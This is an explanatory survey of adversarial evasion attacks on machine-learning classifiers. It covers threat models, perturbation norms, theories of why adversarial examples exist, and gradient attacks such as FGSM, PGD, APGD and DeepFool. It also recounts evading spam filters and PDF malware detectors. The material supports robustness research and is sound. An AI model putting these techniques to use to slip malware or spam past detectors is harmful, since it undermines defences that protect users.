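# Adversarial evasion of machine-learning classifiers: norm-bounded, sparse, text and black-box query attacks

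## What an evasion attack is and how it is described

An evasion attack is a change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning classifier give it the wrong label. For example, a spammer adds harmless words to an email and the filter delivers it. A malware author inserts extra objects into an infected PDF and the scanner passes it as clean. Someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier labels it an ostrich. Evasion happens when the classifier is in use and leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning, which the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines as corrupting the training data or the model itself during training.

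Much of the research concerns images. Pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can optimise them directly with standard numerical methods, which is harder with words or program code.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A 28 × 28 grey image is a list of 784 numbers, and a colour image has three numbers per pixel. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and lorry become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

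The loss is a number that measures how badly this output fits the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. Here, the loss is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and 1.42 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over many examples.

An attacker can use the same method to raise the loss by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. This requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network computes all the entries. For a small perturbation δ, the change in loss is roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. For a four-pixel image with gradient (2, 0.1, −3, 0.5), the perturbation δ = (0.1, 0, −0.3,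 0) raises the loss by about 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.1. The estimate holds only close to the starting point, because the gradient of a deep network changes with the input. Many attacks therefore take a lot of short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### The adversarial example

A classifier f assigns the label f(x) to an input x whose true label is y. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ belongs to a set Δ of permitted perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, uses this definition. Δ should contain only perturbations that leave the true label at y. Otherwise, pasting a photograph of a dog over a photograph of a cat would count as a successful attack. Images also have a box constraint, which requires every value of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1 so that the result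 is still an image.

Researchers rarely check the true label of each altered input. Instead, they limit changes to a size they expect to be too small to alter the label. This is reasonable for faint changes to pixels but much less reliable for text, where one word can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The worst-case part matters because a classifier's robustness to random noise is weak evidence of its robustness to an attacker. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared crafted perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Crafted changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard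 deviation of 1, as large as the whole brightness range, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

A worst-case perturbation need not be the smallest one, though the two are often confused. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. Minimal changes are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker with room to change more will use it to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Among attack algorithms, fixed-budget attacks look for the most damaging perturbation up to a given size, while minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, treats both as versions of one problem in which the attacker balances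 the size of the change against how decisively the classifier errs.

### The threat model

A success rate means little until one knows what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. A statement of these is the threat model.

The main choice of goal is between any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to push the highest wrong-class score above the score of the true class, which means crossing whichever decision boundary is easiest to reach. The smallest perturbation that achieves a targeted attack is never smaller than the smallest untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success. With only two classes, the distinction disappears. Biggio and Roli prefer "error-specific" for targeted attacks and "error-generic" for untargeted ones, because an older security literature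 calls an attack targeted when it singles out a particular user or sample. NIST keeps the more common terms.

Knowledge comes in four grades:

- **White-box:** the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients.
- **Score-based:** the attacker can send inputs to the model and read the scores or probabilities that come back.
- **Label-only:** the attacker can send inputs but gets back only the predicted label.
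- **No queries:** the attacker prepares the input on a surrogate, a model of their own, and relies on transfer, meaning that an example made for one model also fools another.

White-box access is a strong assumption about a real attacker, but researchers assume it to test the worst case. People often group the other three as "black-box", and NIST adds "gray-box" for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals, and can collect similar pictures.

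Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries. Outside the white-box setting, a query is one input sent to the target. Cinà and colleagues extend the measure to white-box attacks by counting each forward pass and each backward pass as one query, so an attack that takes 1,000 ordinary gradient steps uses 2,000 queries. Without a rule like this, an attack can look better than others merely because it ran for longer.

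What the attacker may change depends on the domain. Malicious code must still work after it is changed. Adding an object to a PDF is easy, but removing one can corrupt the file, so someone attacking a PDF scanner may only be able to add objects. For images, the usual rule is a limit on the size of δ, which requires a way to measure size.

### Measuring the perturbation

Four measures, called norms, cover nearly all of the image work. For the four-pixel perturbation above, δ = (0.1, 0, −0.3, 0), their values are as follows.

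| Norm | What it measures | Value for δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.3 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length, √(0.1² + 0.3²) | about 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.4 |
| ℓ0 | Number of values changed | 2 |

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but it is commonly called one. The cap is called the budget, written ε for the first three measures and k for the count. A δ that meets one budget can far exceed another. This one satisfies k = 2 but exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 by a factor of three. The choice of norm also largely determines whether an attack makes faint changes across the whole image or strong ones in a few pixels.

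Two datasets recur throughout the image literature, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, so each input has 3,072 values. ImageNet has larger photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes. The usual ℓ∞ budgets, which Croce and colleagues adopt for their ranking, are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The denominator is 255 because computers store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which excludes some perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget allows. For example, a perturbation that moved all 3,072 values by 8/255 would have an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

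These limits are conventions that researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same. Croce and colleagues call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 may still fail on a rotated picture or one with shifted colours.

### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified within the budget, and robust accuracy is the share the classifier still gets right. The two should add up to 100% but often don't, because studies use different denominators. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack flips 450 of them. Robust accuracy is 45%. Under the definition in *AttackBench*, the success rate is 55%, since the 100 images the classifier already got wrong count as successes with a perturbation of size zero. A study that attacks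 only the 900 correctly labelled images would report a success rate of 50% for the same attack.

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable. For budgets in the norms above, the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, as Croce and colleagues note. An attack can only show that an input is vulnerable. If it fails, a better attack may succeed, so any robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound on the true figure. Because this bound depends on the strongest attack used, RobustBench runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on every entry.

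Reporting robust accuracy at a single budget can also hide differences that appear at other budgets. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that begins at ordinary accuracy, where ε = 0, and falls as the budget grows. The curves of two classifiers can cross, so the one that is more accurate on unmodified inputs does worse under attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that an attack may perform well at one ε and poorly at another. For minimum-norm attacks, papers often report the median perturbation size instead, which is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

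### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli trace the subject to spam filtering, a decade before the work of Szegedy and colleagues on deep networks appeared at a conference in 2014. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research. Both reject the 2014 starting date that many accounts give.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows exactly how the filter works. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word in an email. The spammer's best move was to add the words that counted most strongly towards "legitimate", up to a limit of 20. On a corpus with 481 spam emails, the filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it. Replacing words with synonyms, which keeps the sales pitch roughly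 intact, got 408 through. A filter designed to counter the spammer's strategy missed only 93 of the emails with added words, but it was built with knowledge of the spammer's costs and payoffs.

A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees only which ones the filter blocks, which makes this an early label-only attack. The attacker starts from a message that gets through and works back towards the intended spam, undoing changes or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter still lets the message pass. Against one type of linear filter, trained on Hotmail messages, an attacker with a list of 1,000 common words needed a median of 12 word changes and about 10,000 queries. Evading a naive Bayes filter took 34 changes and 25,000 queries.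 These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a usable starting point, which were 28% of runs for the first type of filter and 16% for naive Bayes.

All of these filters were linear. Each word had a fixed weight, so an attacker only had to find the words with the most weight. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector of malicious PDFs using a nonlinear support vector machine, then a standard classifier, and the most aggressive evasion they could devise worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. As Biggio and Roli point out, that attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how the detector would perform against a stronger attack.

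The stronger attack came the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a conference paper that included Šrndić and Laskov as co-authors and went online only later. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's score. Each step moves the file's features in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score fastest, and if the result lies beyond the permitted distance, the algorithm pulls it back to the edge. The attack continues past the decision boundary because a defender could catch a file that only just crosses it by adjusting the threshold slightly. In the PDF experiment, the features were keyword counts, which the attacker could only increase. Five to ten additions were enough to evade a linear support vector machine almost every time. The nonlinear version was somewhat harder to evade.

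Neural networks at first seemed much more robust in this experiment, but this was because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate ones, evasion became much more frequent. The attack worked nearly as well with a surrogate trained on only 100 files as it did with the exact model.

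Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while studying what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen class, expecting, by Biggio and Roli's account, to see visible alterations to the object or its background. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the chosen label, keeping every pixel within its valid range. For every network and every image they tried, they found a misclassified version that was hard to tell from the original, which they called an adversarial example. Some of these examples also fooled other networks, though unevenly. Examples made for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a similar network with layers of 100 units, while those made for the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate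 on the larger one.

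## How the choice of norm shapes the change

The simplest classifier to attack is a linear one, whose score w·x is a sum of the input values weighted by fixed weights w. A perturbation δ changes that score by w·δ, whatever the input. An attacker who wants to raise the score chooses the δ within budget that maximizes w·δ, and one who wants to lower it uses −δ instead. The best δ differs greatly between norms.

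### The worst change to a linear score

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each value can move by up to ε, however far the others move. Moving value i by ε in the direction of its weight's sign adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, which is the most that value can add. The worst perturbation therefore moves every value by exactly ε and shifts the score by a total of ε‖w‖₁.

An ℓ2 budget limits the length of δ but not its direction. The shift equals the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so it reaches its maximum, ε‖w‖2, when δ has length ε and points along w. Each value then moves in proportion to its weight.

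An ℓ1 budget of ε limits the sum of the absolute changes to all values. Changing value i by 0.1 can shift the score by 0.1|wᵢ|, so without other limits the attacker should change only the value whose weight is largest in absolute value, for a shift of ε‖w‖∞. But a pixel can change by at most 1. With a budget of 12, the attacker pushes the pixel with the largest weight to its limit, then the next, and changes at least 12 pixels.

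An ℓ0 budget limits only how many values can change, so the attacker moves each chosen value as far as the box constraint allows. The attacker ranks the values by |wᵢ| times the room left in the useful direction and changes the top k. A pixel at 0.9 with a positive weight can rise by only 0.1, so it is a worse choice than a pixel at 0 with a fifth of the weight.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives one rule that covers the first three cases and extends to any differentiable classifier if the gradient of the loss replaces w. For small ε, the worst ℓp perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is called the dual of the ℓp norm, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other and ℓ2 is its own dual.

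The table compares two linear scores with 3,072 inputs each, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. In the first, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. In the second, 100 weights have size 0.1 and the rest have size about 0.007, which keeps ‖w‖1 at 30.72. Both columns assume that an attack can change an input value by as much as 1 if needed.

| Budget | Shift, equal weights | Shift, 100 large weights |
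|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| ℓ2 of 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| ℓ1 of 12 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Values needed to shift by 0.96 (ℓ0) | 97 | 10 |

Concentrating the weights doesn't change how effective the ℓ∞ attack is, because that depends only on their sum. It makes the ℓ1 attack ten times as effective and lets an ℓ0 attack succeed by changing about 90% fewer values. Sparse attacks therefore work better when the gradient is spread more unevenly.

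The entries in the first column differ because of the budgets. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 or an ℓ1 budget of about 96 is just enough to move every value by 8/255, and either would also give a shift of 0.96.

### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

Other values of p are also possible. For p between 1 and 2, the same derivation makes each change proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1), as long as no pixel hits its limit. If one value has ten times the weight of another, it changes ten times as much at p = 2, 100 times as much at p = 1.5 and about 2,150 times as much at p = 1.3. On this reasoning, perturbations should grow sparser as p falls towards 1.

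Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested ℓp attacks on nine image networks and four datasets, varying p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. To make the attacks equally effective, they set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. They measured sparsity mainly with two indices of how unequally the change is spread over the pixels, one of them the Gini index. Unlike a strict ℓ0 count, these indices ignore tiny changes. They counted a perturbation as smooth if blurring it, or approximating each pixel from its neighbours, altered it little.

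Smoothness rose with p and levelled off near 1.4. Sparsity mostly fell as p rose, but it peaked near 1.3 instead of at 1. The best compromise between the two was a p between 1.3 and 1.5, near 1.3 for convolutional networks and somewhat higher for most transformers. The sparsity peak is less certain than the other results, because the attack algorithm used for other values of p does not work at p = 1. Duhme and colleagues had to use a different algorithm there, and they found that the switch itself changed the sparsity. Against networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, attacks with p near 1 had to change almost the whole image.

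### Why small changes add up

The 0.96 in the table is the sum of 3,072 contributions of about 0.0003 each, all with the same sign. If the signs were random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017. That is smaller by a factor of about 55, the square root of the number of inputs. Random noise is therefore much less harmful than a crafted perturbation of the same size.

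Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by showing how small changes to many inputs add up in a linear model. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. A model therefore doesn't need to be highly nonlinear to be vulnerable. They tested a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Logistic regression is linear up to its final step, so choosing the direction of each input's change from the sign of its weight gives exactly the worst-case perturbation.

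*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) objects that the unperturbed score w·x also grows with the number of inputs, so a fixed ε may never be enough to cross the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues partly answer this objection by correcting the argument. Networks normally start training with weights that shrink as 1/√n, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. The worst shift then grows as √n instead of n, while ordinary scores stay about the same size. They proved that untrained networks of most common architectures show this growth. In experiments it persisted after training, but weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

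Deep networks are only partly linear. Many use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, which makes the network exactly linear within each of many small regions. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of one such network along the attack direction and saw long, nearly straight segments. They also tried a strongly nonlinear model that responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. A network built from linear pieces misclassified 89.4%, with 97.6% confidence.

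*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested more directly whether a network is linear all the way from an image to its adversarial version, by computing exactly which linear regions lie on the line between them. The two ends lay in different regions, and the line crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did, so the strict assumption of linearity is false. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless found that the gradient at the starting point predicted most of the damage. Both results can hold if neighbouring regions have similar slopes, because a linear approximation is then good over small perturbation budgets even though the network is not exactly linear.

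### Predictive but fragile features

The linear account explains how a small perturbation can have a large effect, but not why a trained network has steep gradients along patterns that mean nothing to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these patterns are real signals in the data, which the network uses because they help it predict.

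A feature here is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. For images x with labels y of +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards robust and non-robust features equally.

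In their main experiment, they relabelled a training set. They perturbed each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen target class, then stored it under that class's label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of cats filed under "dog". They trained a new network on it from scratch and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing useful.

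On CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy when the targets were random, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a harder version, the target depended on the true class, so that every cat might be labelled "dog". A network that relied on the visible content would then have classified real cats as dogs, but accuracy was still 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge Gabriel Goh's finding that a little of the accuracy in the random version comes from robust features that leak through the perturbation. That objection applies less to the harder version, because relying on robust features there would lead to wrong answers.

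The experiment shows that some adversarial perturbations carry real signal, but not that all do. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and a network trained on these perturbed images did not learn to classify ordinary ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on the relabelled sets gave 62.0% and 33.4% accuracy, but only 11.3% and 7.8% when the sets were built from non-transferable examples.

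They call examples of the second kind adversarial bugs and estimated how common these are by training four more copies of a network from different random starting points. They count an adversarial example as a bug, a weakness of the original network alone, if it hardly changes the copies' combined output. By their loosest threshold, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual 8/255. Bugs are also fragile. After a random crop, flip, small rotation or colour change, about 86% of the deliberately non-transferable examples went back to their original label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. The method assumes that all the copies learn the same features, so if only one copy had learned a real feature, it would be counted as a bug. Even so, the results support Ilyas and colleagues at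 the budgets most studies use, and Nakkiran at the smallest ones.

They also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and reported that ordinary training on these images gave a robust classifier. This claim has held up less well. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, a network trained this way kept 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8/255. Removing fragile features from the data was not enough, because the new network used the remaining features in fragile ways.

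The nature of the fragile features is less settled. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are small patterns entangled with robust features, and so less alien than they look. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose an explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions. Changes to several features can then interfere with one another. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they report only that changing robustness changed superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability comes from the toy models.

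### High-dimensional geometry

A third account holds that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space, whatever the classifier has learned. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for a simple artificial dataset that a model's error rate limits how far the average point can be from the nearest error, and that this limit is the same for all models with that error rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses a related theorem for inputs with Gaussian noise. The theorem implies that, for a given error rate, errors are furthest from typical inputs when the decision boundary is flat.

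*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to images, treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Suppose the classifier labels at most half of the cube "cat". The points within an ℓ2 distance of ε from the rest of the cube, including the rest itself, then fill at least 1 − e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. At ε = 1 this is 99.3%, although the diagonal of a cube with 3,072 dimensions is 55 long. At most 0.7% of the cube is therefore safe, meaning that it is labelled "cat" and no change of length 1 or less alters the label. A random cat image is safe with a probability of at most 0.7% times U, where U is the peak density of cat images compared with an even spread over the cube.

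The strength of the guarantee depends on the norm. For ℓ0, allowing changes to 97 of 3,072 values leaves at most about 9% of the cube safe. For ℓ∞ at 8/255, the theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve the bound much, because some regions of the cube grow almost as slowly as it allows.

U is the weak point of the argument for real images. If cat images all lie within a thousandth of the cube, U is at least 1,000 and the guarantee at ε = 1 disappears. Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged digits to show that higher dimension alone does not make images easier to attack. Replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block quadruples the dimension, but the ℓ2 change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, as does the ℓ2 length of the image. They also found that CIFAR-10 pictures were far easier to attack than enlarged digits of nearly the same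 dimension, and attributed this to the pictures' greater variety.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected a misprint in the bound and tested the bound on photographs and AI-generated images in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The image classes were so tightly clustered that the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, and so guaranteed nothing. Higher resolution still made attacks easier. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels cut the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate by a factor of about 6 to more than 20, depending on the dataset, even against the most robust network at each size. If vulnerability grew exactly as √n, the factor would be 39. The trend therefore fits a weakened form of the linear account at least as well as it fits an explanation based on the geometry of the data, but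 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

Some recent theory also suggests that adversarial examples arise partly from the networks themselves. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples before any training.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how widely the images that a trained network assigns to one class vary. They started from random noise, changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class, and repeated this many times. The resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real images of a class varied along about 10 by the same measure. If the inputs a network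 classifies as "cat" nearly fill the space, every picture of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with smaller "cat" regions were more robust, as this explanation predicts. But the measurement itself may produce part of that pattern. In a network that is easy to fool, the search stops close to the noise it started from, so the images it finds keep the noise's spread in all directions.

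## Gradient attacks that change every pixel slightly

With white-box access, an attacker can apply the rules for linear scores to a neural network by using the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. But the gradient changes as the image changes, so the direction that increases the loss fastest at the original image may work poorly near the limit on perturbation size.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

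The simplest attack ignores this difficulty. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x, and the sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. A pixel with a gradient entry of 0.001 moves as far as one with an entry of 5, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. The attacker then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 version moves a distance of ε along the gradient, and a targeted version lowers the loss for the attacker's chosen label instead of raising it for the true one.

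The attack takes one forward and one backward pass. With ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of CIFAR-10 test images and assign the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the pixel values, so this ε isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test of robustness, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack. The update is

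xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest permitted one. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. Under ℓ2, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long. For example, (0.12, 0.09) has length 0.15, so a budget of 0.1 reduces it to (0.08, 0.06).

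Take an image of two pixels, both at 0.5, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Suppose that changing the pixels by a and b raises the loss by 2a + b − 30ab, so that the gradient is (2 − 30b, 1 − 30a). At the original image the gradient is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The loss then changes by 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0, and the attack has achieved nothing. PGD with a step size of 0.06 does better:

1. Both gradient entries are positive, so both pixels rise by 0.06. The loss is now 0.072 higher than at the start.
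2. The gradient at the new point is (0.2, −0.8). The first pixel's change grows to 0.12, which the projection cuts to 0.1, and the second pixel returns to its original value. The loss is now 0.2 higher than at the start.

Two more steps lead to the perturbation (0.1, −0.1), which raises the loss by 0.4, the most this budget allows. But a run that began at (−0.08, 0.08) would end at (−0.1, 0.1) and raise the loss by only 0.2. Attackers therefore often start PGD from several random points within the budget and keep the best result.

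The extra steps matter most against networks that have undergone adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues trained one such network on CIFAR-10, and it classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps of 2/255 and 45.8% under 20 steps. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a similar network kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM and 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD. Running 100 steps from each of 20 random starts lowered accuracy to 89.3%.

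Madry et al. (2018) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, so Madry et al. conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD can still make a network look far more robust than it is, and traced these failures to the cross-entropy loss and the fixed step size.

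### Why the loss matters

The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The true class has weight p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives it, and every other class is weighted by its own probability. If the network is almost certain of the true class, all these weights are close to zero. An attack that uses only the signs of the gradient can still work with small values, but computers round extremely small numbers to zero, and the attack doesn't change a pixel whose gradient entry is exactly zero.

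For example, multiplying the earlier logits for cat, dog and lorry (2.0, 1.0 and 0.1) by 200 leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the probability of "dog" from 0.24 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. The gradient vanishes, although the image is exactly as close to the decision boundary as before. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to the attacker while adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient entries were almost all zero, on which PGD was ineffective. Dividing the network's logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

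The margin loss avoids the problem by using the logits directly. It is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, here 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, and it becomes positive exactly when the label changes. Its gradient doesn't fade as the network becomes more confident, because the two logits always have weights of +1 and −1. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so extreme rescaling could in principle bring the problem back. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. This difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is −1.0/1.9 = −0.53 in the example, and it stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a positive constant.

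### APGD's automatic step size

With a large step size, PGD moves quickly but can jump back and forth over a maximum, while with a small one it may get stuck near the start. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations for most fixed step sizes, so running it longer helps little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), leaves the user to choose only the number of iterations.

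APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range of a pixel. Each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move, a form of momentum. At fixed checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. With 100 iterations these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the first phase explores longest. It halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

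- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. The table gives the average robust accuracy that Croce and Hein measured on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the fixed-step version that was strongest most often, which uses the same momentum and a step size of ε/4.

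| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss helped more than changing the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin or DLR loss lowered the average by more than four points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses had similar averages, but on a single network the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. Under ℓ2, the choice of loss made little difference.

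### Finding the smallest perturbation

The attacks so far use a fixed perturbation limit, ε. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. This is harder because an attacker can enforce a fixed limit by projection, but no simple projection leads to the nearest point with a different label.

*DeepFool* (2015) solves the problem by treating the network as linear at each step. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w·x + b, the shortest ℓ2 route to the boundary is δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖². If f(x) = 0.5 and w = (3, 4), then δ = (−0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1. With more classes and a nonlinear network, DeepFool estimates the distance to each wrong class's boundary in this way, moves to the nearest one and repeats until the label changes. A final push, such as multiplying the perturbation by 1.02, takes the point over the boundary (*Adversarial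 Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). DeepFool is fast but greedy, so it may not find the smallest perturbation. The later FAB attack, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), also uses estimated boundaries, but can restart from random points at half the distance of the best perturbation so far.

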